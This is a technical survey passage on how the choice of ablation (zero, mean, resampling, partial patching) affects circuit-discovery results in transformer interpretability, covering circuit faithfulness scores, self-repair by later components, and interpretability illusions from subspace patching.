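Mean ablation is central to the method in OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The researchers trained transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and a person can trace them. The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

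As in Subnetwork Probing, the search learns which nodes to ablate and freezes each one at its mean for all prompts and all positions in the text. The target task loss is usually 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer if that probability is the same on every prompt. One of the resulting circuits, which closes strings, has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

The means come from the whole range of code used in training, so unlike the template averages of Wang and colleagues, they also remove most of what a task's prompts have in common. For example, if every prompt contains an open string, a frozen node no longer carries that information, and the circuit has to compute it itself or work without it.

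One step of the method resembles optimal ablation. The pruned models often gave badly scaled probabilities, so the researchers fitted a scale and a shift for the final logits before measuring the loss. They write that it is unclear whether this is justified in general. Like the constants fitted in optimal ablation, the scale and shift do not depend on the individual prompt, but they can make a circuit look better than its raw output would.

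*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes ablation on an even smaller scale. An automatic procedure ablates a single weight, records the effect across many texts, and proposes an explanation of when the weight matters. The explanation's score depends partly on the share of the ablation effect it accounts for, so the explanation would also have to account for any distortion the ablation causes.

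In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the pruning experiments on small models trained on simple stories, replacing removed activations with either means or zeros. Zeros gave smaller circuits in almost every comparison, so Drori used zeros from then on. A commenter reported usually finding the opposite in their own experiments, which suggests that neither value gives smaller circuits in general.

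Drori then found several signs that the circuits did not match the models they came from:

- **A nonsense task.** Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that continued a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one, with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes.
- **A missing step.** In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name. In a pruned circuit, the same head attended equally to every word and still produced the right pronoun, because the remaining nodes responded almost only to names.
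- **Changed roles.** One node detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.
- **Different generalisation.** The circuits had to complete sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Drori pruned only on prompts where the two people were of opposite genders. On prompts with two people of the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits almost always failed. They had apparently learned to output the opposite of the second person's gender.

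Layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, partly explains this. Pruning makes the activations smaller, so the last rescaling enlarges whatever is left and can turn a weak signal for the right word into a strong one. When Drori fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss. Generalisation improved in one model but got worse in another.

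These results are direct evidence against pruning with zeros. They are weaker evidence about the OpenAI circuits, for which the researchers replaced activations with their means. Drori later thought that using means might have given more faithful circuits, but with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing between "he" and "she". If so, choosing the ablation that gives the smallest circuit favors small size over faithfulness.

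A commenter who had seen similar behaviour suggested that the problem is ablating everything outside the circuit at once. With thousands of nodes to choose from, a search can find a set whose removal happens to produce the right answer because the errors cancel out. The commenter proposed adding a second, adversarial search that ablates whichever nodes outside the circuit raise the loss the most and leaves the rest intact. A circuit passes only if it works no matter which outside nodes are ablated, whereas optimal ablation replaces the removed activations with the constants most favourable to the circuit. The adversarial search has to choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could exploit random noise in individual prompts and break even a faithful circuit.

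## How much circuit scores change with the ablation

Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the indirect-object circuit, using mean ablation of nodes and distinguishing between token positions. Miller and colleagues changed these choices and reran the test on the same model and circuit. Some versions gave scores above 100% and others below 0%.

### Retesting the indirect-object circuit

The table shows how each change affected the score.

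| Change to the test | Effect on the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of nodes | Much higher, close to 150% on average |
| Use activations from one ABC prompt instead of an average | Lower |
| Make no distinction between token positions | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts that mention the indirect object second | Higher than with prompts that mention it first |
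| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The change from nodes to edges matters most for judging the circuit, because Wang and colleagues had described it as a set of edges. Their node test left extra connections intact, such as those from the previous token heads to the name mover heads. Without these connections, the circuit's average logit difference is larger than the full model's. At 150%, it is 5.34 instead of 3.56, which makes the right name about 200 times as probable as the wrong one, instead of 35 times. A score of 150% is therefore a worse match than 87%, which is closer to 100%.

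*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a similar problem in a task where the model must copy a token from earlier in the text. Keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's nodes raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over keeping only the circuit's own edges. Testing edges instead of nodes raised the score in one study and lowered it in the other, but in both the node test made the circuit look more faithful than it was.

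Resampling gave lower scores than averages, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes, not for edges. Miller and colleagues could reproduce the published 87% with an average over about four prompts, and averaging over more prompts gave higher scores. These two effects probably have the same cause. An average over a single prompt is a resampled activation, and it still contains that prompt's names. If the prompts are independent, averaging four of them leaves half of the typical fluctuation between prompts, and averaging 100 leaves a tenth. Miller and colleagues suspect that a noisy average pushes the model towards particular wrong names, while a less noisy one only removes information.

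Miller and colleagues also tested the docstring circuit by ablating edges, whereas its discoverers had resampled nodes. The circuit did much better with average values than with resampled ones, so its discoverers could have been more or less confident in it depending on the replacement they used. Distinguishing between token positions lowered this circuit's score, although it had raised the score of the indirect-object circuit.

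Even with a fixed method, scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. For the indirect-object circuit, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues argue that if a circuit really describes the mechanism, its scores should vary little across prompts. When they vary a lot, a good average may come from errors that cancel out, as when scores of 174% and 0% average to 87%.

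The spread may also mean that the model solves different prompts in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits from different variants of the same task can share few edges and do poorly on each other's prompts. When the researchers mixed two tasks that a model handles through distinct mechanisms, existing search methods returned one circuit that combined both mechanisms. This circuit was about as faithful as the circuits found for each task separately, so the average score did not reveal the mixture.

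### Why the order of averaging matters

Suppose the tester uses only two prompts, and the model is much more confident on one of them.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model's logit difference | 4 | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Recovered | 75% | 200% | 137.5% |

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing, which gives 2/2.25, or 89%, and suggests that the circuit is slightly too weak. Dividing first and then averaging the percentages gives 137.5%, which suggests that the circuit is much too strong.

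To see where the difference comes from, write $d_i$ for the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$, $c_i$ for the circuit's, and $r_i = c_i/d_i$ for the share recovered. Then

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i d_i} = \frac{\sum_i d_i\, r_i}{\sum_i d_i}.$$

Wang and colleagues thus take a weighted average of the percentages, in which a prompt counts more if the full model's difference is larger. Here prompt 1 counts eight times as much as prompt 2. Averaging the percentages directly gives every prompt the same weight, but prompts on which the full model's difference is close to zero can dominate the average. If the full model's difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the prompt scores 10,000%. If the full model slightly favors the wrong name, with a difference of −0.5, a circuit that favors the right name with a difference of 1 scores −200%.

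According to Miller and colleagues, a reviewer of the original paper raised this point. Wang and colleagues replied that the mean is linear, so the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. That is true of differences, but calculating a percentage also requires division, which is not linear.

Miller and colleagues consider it more natural to calculate the percentage for each prompt. This suits the question of whether the circuit matches the model on individual prompts, but the mean is a poor summary of such extreme values, and the median is more informative. The ratio of the means is more stable, but it doesn't show that the circuit in the example is too weak on one prompt and twice as strong as the model on the other.

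### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Since nobody knows the correct circuit in a trained model, Miller and colleagues also experimented with compiled transformers. One of them computes, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. For the input "y, x, z, x, w", the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.4.

The model has two layers with one attention head each, but it doesn't use the first head or the second MLP layer. That leaves the input, the first MLP layer, the second head and the output. One edge runs directly from the input to the second head. The input's activation contains both the characters and their positions, but the head uses only the positions from this edge.

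Now suppose the tester ablates this edge:

- **Resampling.** The tester replaces the activation with the one from "z, w, w, y, x". The characters change, but the head ignores them on this edge. The positions are still 1 to 5, so the output is still correct and the edge does not belong to the circuit.
- **Zero ablation.** The tester replaces the activation with zeros, which removes the positions too. The head no longer has information that it needs, so the output is wrong and the edge belongs to the circuit.

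Mean ablation keeps position information if it uses a separate average for each position, and removes it if it uses a single average over all positions.

The study that introduced ACDC had used this model and another compiled one, which reverses a sequence, to compare ACDC with Subnetwork Probing and a method that scores heads using gradients. None of the three search algorithms fully recovered the supposedly correct circuits. But the researchers had defined those circuits by zero ablation, while the algorithms searched by resampling or an approximation of it. Two of the algorithms also worked with nodes, although the correct circuits consisted of edges.

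Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuits as the edges needed under resampling and adapted the two node-based algorithms to edges. All three algorithms then recovered both circuits perfectly. They had seemed to fail because the original definition of the correct circuits didn't match the way the algorithms searched. Overlap with a published circuit can therefore be a misleading measure of a search algorithm if the people who found that circuit used a different ablation. The result doesn't show that the algorithms would do as well on real models, which are far larger and have no known program to check a circuit against.

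### Different questions and mistakes

Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly determines the task. They recommend zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model produce a name at all, and averages over prompts of the same kind if it should include only what determines which of the names the model produces. In an online discussion of their work, a reader pointed out that an average over ordinary web text should work as well as zeros for finding the broader circuit, and one of the researchers agreed. Which prompts are averaged therefore matters as much as the decision to use an average.

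This explains only some disagreements. Two ablations test different things if one removes information that the other keeps and that information accounts for the difference in their scores. The position edge is a clear case: the tester can predict the disagreement and could check the explanation by restoring only the positions after a zero ablation.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes an example in a trained model. In one of its coding tasks, each prompt has a partner that uses the same variable name. If the replacement activations come from the partner, the ablated parts of the model still carry that name, so the test doesn't show whether the circuit includes the parts that copy it to the final token. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit has to include those parts. In early experiments, the researchers found it much easier to get good scores with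 activations from the partner, but the resulting circuits were unsatisfying.

Other disagreements come from mistakes in the test, such as ablating nodes to check a claim about edges, or ignoring the token positions that a claim names. Using too few prompts for an average is also a mistake, because it adds noise without testing anything different about the circuit.

A circuit for recalling which sport a famous athlete plays shows why scores from different ablations need different baselines. The model has to choose between three sports. It is right about a third of the time when all its activations are replaced with averages, as expected from guessing. It is never right when they are replaced with resampled activations, because these always come from an athlete who plays a different sport. The published circuit also scored 0% under resampling. Miller and colleagues don't count this against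 the researchers who found the circuit, because those researchers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact. Ablating the circuit itself destroyed performance with both kinds of replacement.

It can be hard to tell whether an ablation is a mistake or a test of something different. In a forum post from May 2026, a researcher working in their spare time describes training a sparse autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature responded to the second occurrence of a repeated word. The researcher ablated the attention heads in the same layer one at a time to find which ones drove the feature.

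| Head | Change in the feature, zero ablation | Change in the feature, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

The researcher had half-drafted a report on a simple circuit in which head 3 drives the feature, but abandoned that conclusion after trying mean ablation. The post attributes the disagreement between zero and mean ablation to zeros being off-distribution. The choice of averages could also explain it, because they came from the same test sequences, all of which contained a repetition. If head 3 signals repetition about equally on every sequence, mean ablation leaves that signal in place and cannot reveal its effect. Averaging over text without repetitions would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment is a small example that covers one layer of one model and did not include resampling. Removing head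 6 reduced a different feature by about 30% under both ablations, so the two methods do not always disagree.

Larger comparisons also show that switching ablations affects some circuits more than others. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, reports scores for twelve combinations of model and task. With activation patching, every circuit scored at least 0.91, so by that measure all twelve looked similarly good. When the researchers kept only the circuit and set everything else to zero, the scores ranged from 0.24 for Gemma-2-2B to 1.00 for Phi-2, both on the indirect-object task.

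*Circuit Condensation* (2026) found its circuits using replacement activations from corrupted prompts, then tested them with average activations. On the docstring task with averages, a 64-edge circuit in Gemma-3-1B and a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.00, while a 512-edge circuit in Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.92. Circuits that still scored well under other replacements generally contained most of the model's edges, which suggests that the choice of replacement matters more when more of the model is ablated. The researchers claim only that their circuits work with activations from corrupted prompts.

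Some findings barely depend on the ablation. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that sees sums whose answers are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and continues the pattern. When the researchers ablated a group of heads, the model gave the ordinary answer every time, whether they replaced the heads' activations with zeros, averages from ordinary sums, or activations chosen for each prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) suggests that a better experiment can also reduce the dependence. It looked for the backup heads in the indirect-object circuit and scored each ranking of heads on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Ablating one head at a time scored 0.60 with zeros and 0.75 with averages. A method that ablates heads in combination scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four replacements tested.

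### Variation between samples and settings

A circuit can also change with the sample of prompts researchers use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat an edge's importance as a quantity estimated from a sample. The edge's effect on one prompt is a measurement, and a search algorithm averages many of these measurements before deciding which edges to keep.

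In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of every edge was computed on every prompt, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. With EAP, a fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. If an edge has a mean effect of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05, most prompts give an effect between 0.05 and 0.15. If the standard deviation is 0.12, many prompts give a negative effect, and whether the edge is included in the circuit can depend on which prompts are in the sample.

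Méloux and colleagues measured the consequences by bootstrapping, a standard statistical procedure. They drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and reran the search on each. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits with 20 edges each, 16 of them shared, have an index of 16/24, or 0.67. The average over three models and three tasks was 0.56, compared with 0.79 for newly generated prompts and 0.80 for paraphrased ones.

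This order is surprising, because newly generated prompts should vary at least as much as repeated draws from the old ones. The bootstrapped circuits also reproduced the model's answers less often, so the conditions may have differed in more than the sampling. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) provides clearer evidence that sample size matters. In image transformers, the circuits found in repeated searches overlapped more as the number of images rose from 8 to 128, so some of the variation is noise that a larger sample would reduce.

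Méloux and colleagues also varied the search settings. The table shows results for EAP-IG with only the replacement changed. Each number is the Jaccard index between the resulting circuit and the median circuit, which is the most typical of the circuits found with a range of settings.

| Model and task | Average | Average for each position | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
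| Llama-3.2-1B, indirect object | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, indirect object | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, greater-than | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, subject-verb agreement | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Switching between averages and corrupted prompts left the circuit unchanged on GPT-2 small, but sometimes replaced a large part of it in the Llama models. However, the indirect-object circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits are poor, their instability is weak evidence of how stable a good circuit would be.

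Unstable results could mean that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well, but sampling noise and approximation errors can also produce them, so Méloux and colleagues do not conclude that the model has no single correct circuit. The variation also had some order. Across 330 greater-than circuits found with many different settings, only 464 of the 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small ever appeared, and seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index under bootstrapping is above 0.8. The indirect-object circuits they found in GPT-2 small reached 0.67.

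In the preprint *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tried to cover every reasonable way of searching for the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small by combining search objectives, ablations, corrupted prompts, metrics, size thresholds, prompt formats and random samples, all taken from published work. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges. Mahale turned each circuit into a short statement about where the model does the task and how many components it uses. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73% of the time.

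Holding the ablation constant reduced this figure only to 70%, while holding the metric constant reduced it to 59%. Yet the ablation and the choice of corrupted prompt together accounted for most of the variation in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Size differences alone can make the overlap small. If a circuit of 10 edges lies entirely within one of 200, their Jaccard index is only 0.05. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only whether they pointed to early, middle or late layers, 27% of pairs still differed. The figure for random circuits was 38%, so the searches produced more consistent results than chance, but researchers with different settings could still disagree about where in the model the task takes place.

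Circuits with different edges can still share a mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits found on prompts with rarer words generally also worked on prompts with more common words, and vice versa. Mahale's circuits, however, showed almost no agreement in function beyond chance. The results may differ because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* changed only the words in the prompts, whereas Mahale also changed the ablation and the metric, which changed what counted as success.

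### Making the intervention part of the claim

If the score depends on the ablation, a researcher can include the ablation in the claim. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes stating two things before the test: the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ from which the prompts come, and the distribution $\Pi$ from which the interventions come. The claim is then about the average score over both:

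$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X, I)\,].$$

Here $X$ is an input, $I$ is an intervention, such as restoring certain heads, and $Y$ is a score between 0 and 1.

One of Asiaee's experiments uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits and a simplified version that merges 512 units in one layer into 256. The tester swaps some of the simplified network's unit values between two images, makes the matching change in the original network, and checks whether both networks give the same answer. They agreed 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. The simplified network's fidelity therefore depends on how severe the intervention is, and a claim that it is at least 90% faithful would be true at the 10% swap rate but false at 50%.

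The other part of the proposal is a margin of error. If the tester fixes the number of tests in advance, a simple formula gives the number needed for a margin of $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 40}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

A margin of 0.05 requires 738 tests. Researchers often look at the results as they come in and stop when they are satisfied, which makes ordinary margins too narrow. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, which remain valid however often someone checks. With 2,000 tests on the indirect-object task, the simplest kind gave a margin of about 0.07, and one that takes advantage of low variance gave about 0.005.

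For this task, the tester runs the model on a corrupted prompt and restores the circuit's heads from the clean one. Let $g$ be the logit difference. The score is

$$Y = \frac{g_{\text{patched}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corrupted}}},$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1. This removes the extreme percentages that Miller and colleagues found. In the example with two prompts, if the corrupted logit difference is zero, the scores of 75% and 200% become 75% and 100%, and their average is 87.5%. But a circuit that doubled the model's logit difference on every prompt would get a perfect score.

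Circuits of 3 to 13 heads scored between 0.959 and 0.972 on this test. Three name mover heads alone reached 0.964, whereas the 26 heads of Wang and colleagues recovered 87%. This test restores heads in a corrupted run, which is more lenient than the test Wang and colleagues used, so the smaller circuit is not necessarily better. The restored outputs already contain the results of earlier steps on the clean prompt, so the name mover heads can supply the answer even though the circuit leaves out the heads that determine which name they copy. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes the estimate of a score reliable but cannot show that the score measures the right thing.

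## How the rest of the network reacts to an ablation

When a tester overwrites one part of a network, the later parts still run, but on altered inputs. These later parts may compensate for the loss, making an important part look unimportant. If the tester overwrites only a fraction of an activation, the change can reach the output by a route the model does not normally use, so an unimportant part looks important. If the tester overwrites everything outside a circuit, the circuit's own components may behave differently than they do in the intact model.

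### Later components make up for the loss

The backup name mover heads in the indirect-object circuit are one example. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 32-layer Chinchilla language model with 7 billion parameters. The title refers to the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads to replace severed ones.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. Since all components add their outputs to the residual stream, a tester can calculate it without ablating anything. The total effect is the change in the same logit when ablating the layer also changes what the rest of the model computes. They measured it by resampling,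 with activations from 15 other prompts.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect, even though ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and also deprives later layers of information. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation. In one example, after they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Several late MLP layers lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

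When a middle layer was ablated, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If the layer had contributed 2 to the logit, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.6. The response was also very regular at some depths. At layer 23, the size of the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variation in the response across prompts, and nearly all of the response came from MLP layers.

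The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout, the cause Wang and colleagues had suspected, cannot be the only reason models develop backups.

A whole layer is a large thing to remove, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on the Pile, a broad collection of text used to train the Pythia family of open models. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the right token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect:

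$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit. After resampling, its direct effect is close to zero, so $\Delta\text{DE}$ is about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in the later layers of several models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied widely. Ablating the same head led to almost no compensation on some tokens, while on others the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. For some heads with a substantial direct effect, Rushing and Nanda saw no clear relation between that effect and the result of ablating the head. A tester therefore cannot correct an ablation score by assuming that a fixed share of every effect, say 70%, is missing.

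### How much of the repair is a side effect

In Pythia-1B, even heads in the last layer showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. Only the final layer normalisation does, which divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes the logits. Write $S$ for this size in the intact run and $S'$ for the size after the ablation. For a head in the last layer, the logit changes by

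$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Removing a head usually makes the residual stream smaller, so $S/S'$ is above 1 and the normalisation scales up what remains, as it did in Drori's pruned circuits. Suppose the right token's logit is 10 and the ablated head contributed 0.5 of it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. If the ratio is 1.1, the logit becomes 9.5 × 1.1 = 10.45, so it *rises* by 0.45 even though the ablated head supported the right answer.

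Rushing and Nanda observed such rises in Pythia-160M when they replaced a head's output with zeros. On the 2% of tokens where another head in this model had its largest direct effect, the ratio exceeded 1 in 91% of cases under resampling, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. The rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so on its own it makes the model more confident without changing which token ranks first. It can therefore distort logit-based scores without changing accuracy.

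On average, layer normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to clip each token's value to between 0 and 100% to keep extreme cases from dominating the average. They also describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if other components make up for another 30% of the direct effect, layer normalisation accounts for half of the repair.

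Part of the remaining repair comes from later neurons that normally counteract the head. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right token's logit, and a later neuron responds to the head's output by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The ablation correctly measures how much the intact model's output depends on the head, since the head's net contribution is 0.3. The head's direct effect of 1 overstates that dependence.

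A few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, yet when Rushing and Nanda ablated one of its late heads, a single neuron in the final layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible varied from prompt to prompt. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, with effects that largely cancelled out, so a short list of neurons does not fully describe the response.

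Backup heads are different because they do something after the ablation that they did not do before it. Rushing and Nanda tentatively explain this with the iterative inference hypothesis, which holds that many layers each treat the current state of the residual stream as a provisional guess and improve it. Several heads might then be able to copy a name, with the earliest doing so and leaving a signal that the name has been copied. If a tester ablated that head, the signal would be missing and a later head would copy the name.

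Some evidence supports this hypothesis. On ordinary text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation, and they also start copying them on the indirect-object task if they receive the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. Rushing and Nanda also found heads whose direct effect shrinks when the tester feeds their own output back into their input, as expected if that output signals that the task is done. But they had the impression that induction heads and previous token heads are not self-repaired, which would mean the hypothesis describes only some of the network. Another possible cause, which McGrath and colleagues suggest but did not test, is that training occasionally breaks parts of the network, which would favour networks that can cope with the loss.

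How much self-repair is a product of the ablation therefore depends on its source. The rescaling is a side effect of changing the size of the residual stream. Anti-erasure reflects a dependence that also exists in the intact model. Backup heads use an ability the model already has, but the ablation activates it. Rushing and Nanda warn that more cases may turn out to be side effects like the rescaling. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, holding the normalisation factor at its original value while ablating, or using path patching.

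They are fairly optimistic about circuit searches, because a search has to separate important components from unimportant ones and the differences are usually large. If one head has an effect of 2 and another an effect of 0.01, 70% repair of the first still leaves it with a measured effect of 0.6. The risk of missing a component is greater near the threshold, and on narrow tasks where the repair may be complete. McGrath and colleagues raise a harder question, which an ablation score does not settle: which layer to credit when one produces the answer in the intact model but another would have produced it if the first were removed.

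### A dormant pathway

Self-repair can hide a component that matters. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe the opposite error, which arises when a tester replaces only part of a component's activation. Researchers do this because a single component often carries several pieces of information. An activation is a list of numbers, and one piece of information may correspond to a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of those numbers. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, the tester measures how far the activations on prompts A and B extend along it, $p_A$ and $p_B$, and moves B's activation by the difference:

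$$a_B^{\text{patched}} = a_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v.$$

Everything orthogonal to $v$ is unchanged. If the output on B now looks like the output on A, this suggests, but does not prove, that the model represents the difference between the two prompts along $v$.

A two-dimensional example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a component's activation consists of two numbers, and later parts of the model use only the second. The activation is (1, 0) on prompt A and (−1, 0) on prompt B. The first number differs between the prompts but cannot affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call its direction causally disconnected. The second could affect the output but is the same on both prompts, so its direction is dormant. The tester now patches from A into B in several ways.

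| Part replaced | Activation on B after the patch | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| First number | (1, 0) | None |
| Second number | (−1, 0) | None |
| Both numbers | (1, 0) | None |
| Diagonal direction, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, 1) | The second number rises from 0 to 1 |

Along the diagonal, A lies at 0.71 and B at −0.71, so the tester adds 1.41 times the diagonal, which is (1, 1), to B's activation. The prompts differ only in the first number, but the patch changes both numbers equally. The resulting activation is at right angles to both originals, and neither prompt produces it. Replacing one direction in the activation has an effect even though replacing the whole activation has none.

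Makelov and colleagues also built a tiny network in which the patch gives exactly the expected answer. It turns an input $x$ into three hidden numbers, $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second plus the third, which is always $x$. For an input of 3, the hidden numbers are (3, 0, 3). Patching from an input of 5 along the diagonal of the first two numbers gives (4, 1, 3), and the output becomes 2 + 3 = 5. Patching the third number, which passes on the input in the intact network, would also give 5, so the tester cannot tell from the output which patch was made in the right place.

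They then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The MLP layer in layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name mover heads. Wang and colleagues had found that it contributed little. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), a gradient-descent method, to look for a direction that changes the output as if the two names had swapped places. They searched both this layer and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's logit difference and how often it made the model choose the wrong name.

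| Part patched | Reduction in logit difference | Wrong name chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Patching a single direction in the MLP layer removed almost half of the logit difference, while patching the whole layer slightly helped the model. The direction's effect fell to 13.5% when Makelov and colleagues removed its disconnected part, which cannot influence the output. Both results fit the two-dimensional example. The direction in the residual stream, by contrast, kept most of its effect (127.5%) without its disconnected part, and they regard it as a faithful representation of the names' positions.

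MLP layers are especially prone to the error. In GPT-2 small, each has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions cannot affect the layer's output. This creates many disconnected directions, some of which may happen to vary with the prompt. Makelov and colleagues expect to find misleading directions in almost any MLP layer between two components that exchange information.

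They report the same problem with factual recall, where patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of the layer's weights. So an edit could change a fact by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store it. This would explain why Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits work whether or not the edited layer appears to contain the fact.

### The dispute over illusions

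Makelov and colleagues call these findings interpretability illusions. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject that description in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion, so the test may reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues themselves would accept. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions, but still credit the examples with advancing the field. Geiger had helped develop DAS, the method under criticism.

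The tiny network shows why the definition is open to dispute. With an input of 3, the third hidden number contributes 3 to the output. If the first two numbers are split into the diagonal direction and the direction at right angles to it, the diagonal contributes 3 and the other direction contributes −3. In this description, the diagonal carries the input, but the other direction always cancels its contribution, and the patch changes only the diagonal. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that in this network the labels "dormant" and "disconnected" depend on the choice of axes.

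They do not think this defense applies to the directions found in trained models, because redrawing the axes there would mean mixing the activations of separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. They also find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain two representations of the same information that cancel each other out.

The result for the whole MLP layer supports them, since replacing all of a layer that the model relied on should matter, but it is not decisive alone because self-repair could also hide the layer's effect. The drop from 46.7% to 13.5% is stronger evidence, because it shows that most of the patch's effect depended on differences between prompts that the rest of the model cannot read. Anyone who claims that a direction represents something can run the same check by removing its disconnected part and patching again. Someone who only wants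 to steer the model's output has less need for this check, because the patch works either way.

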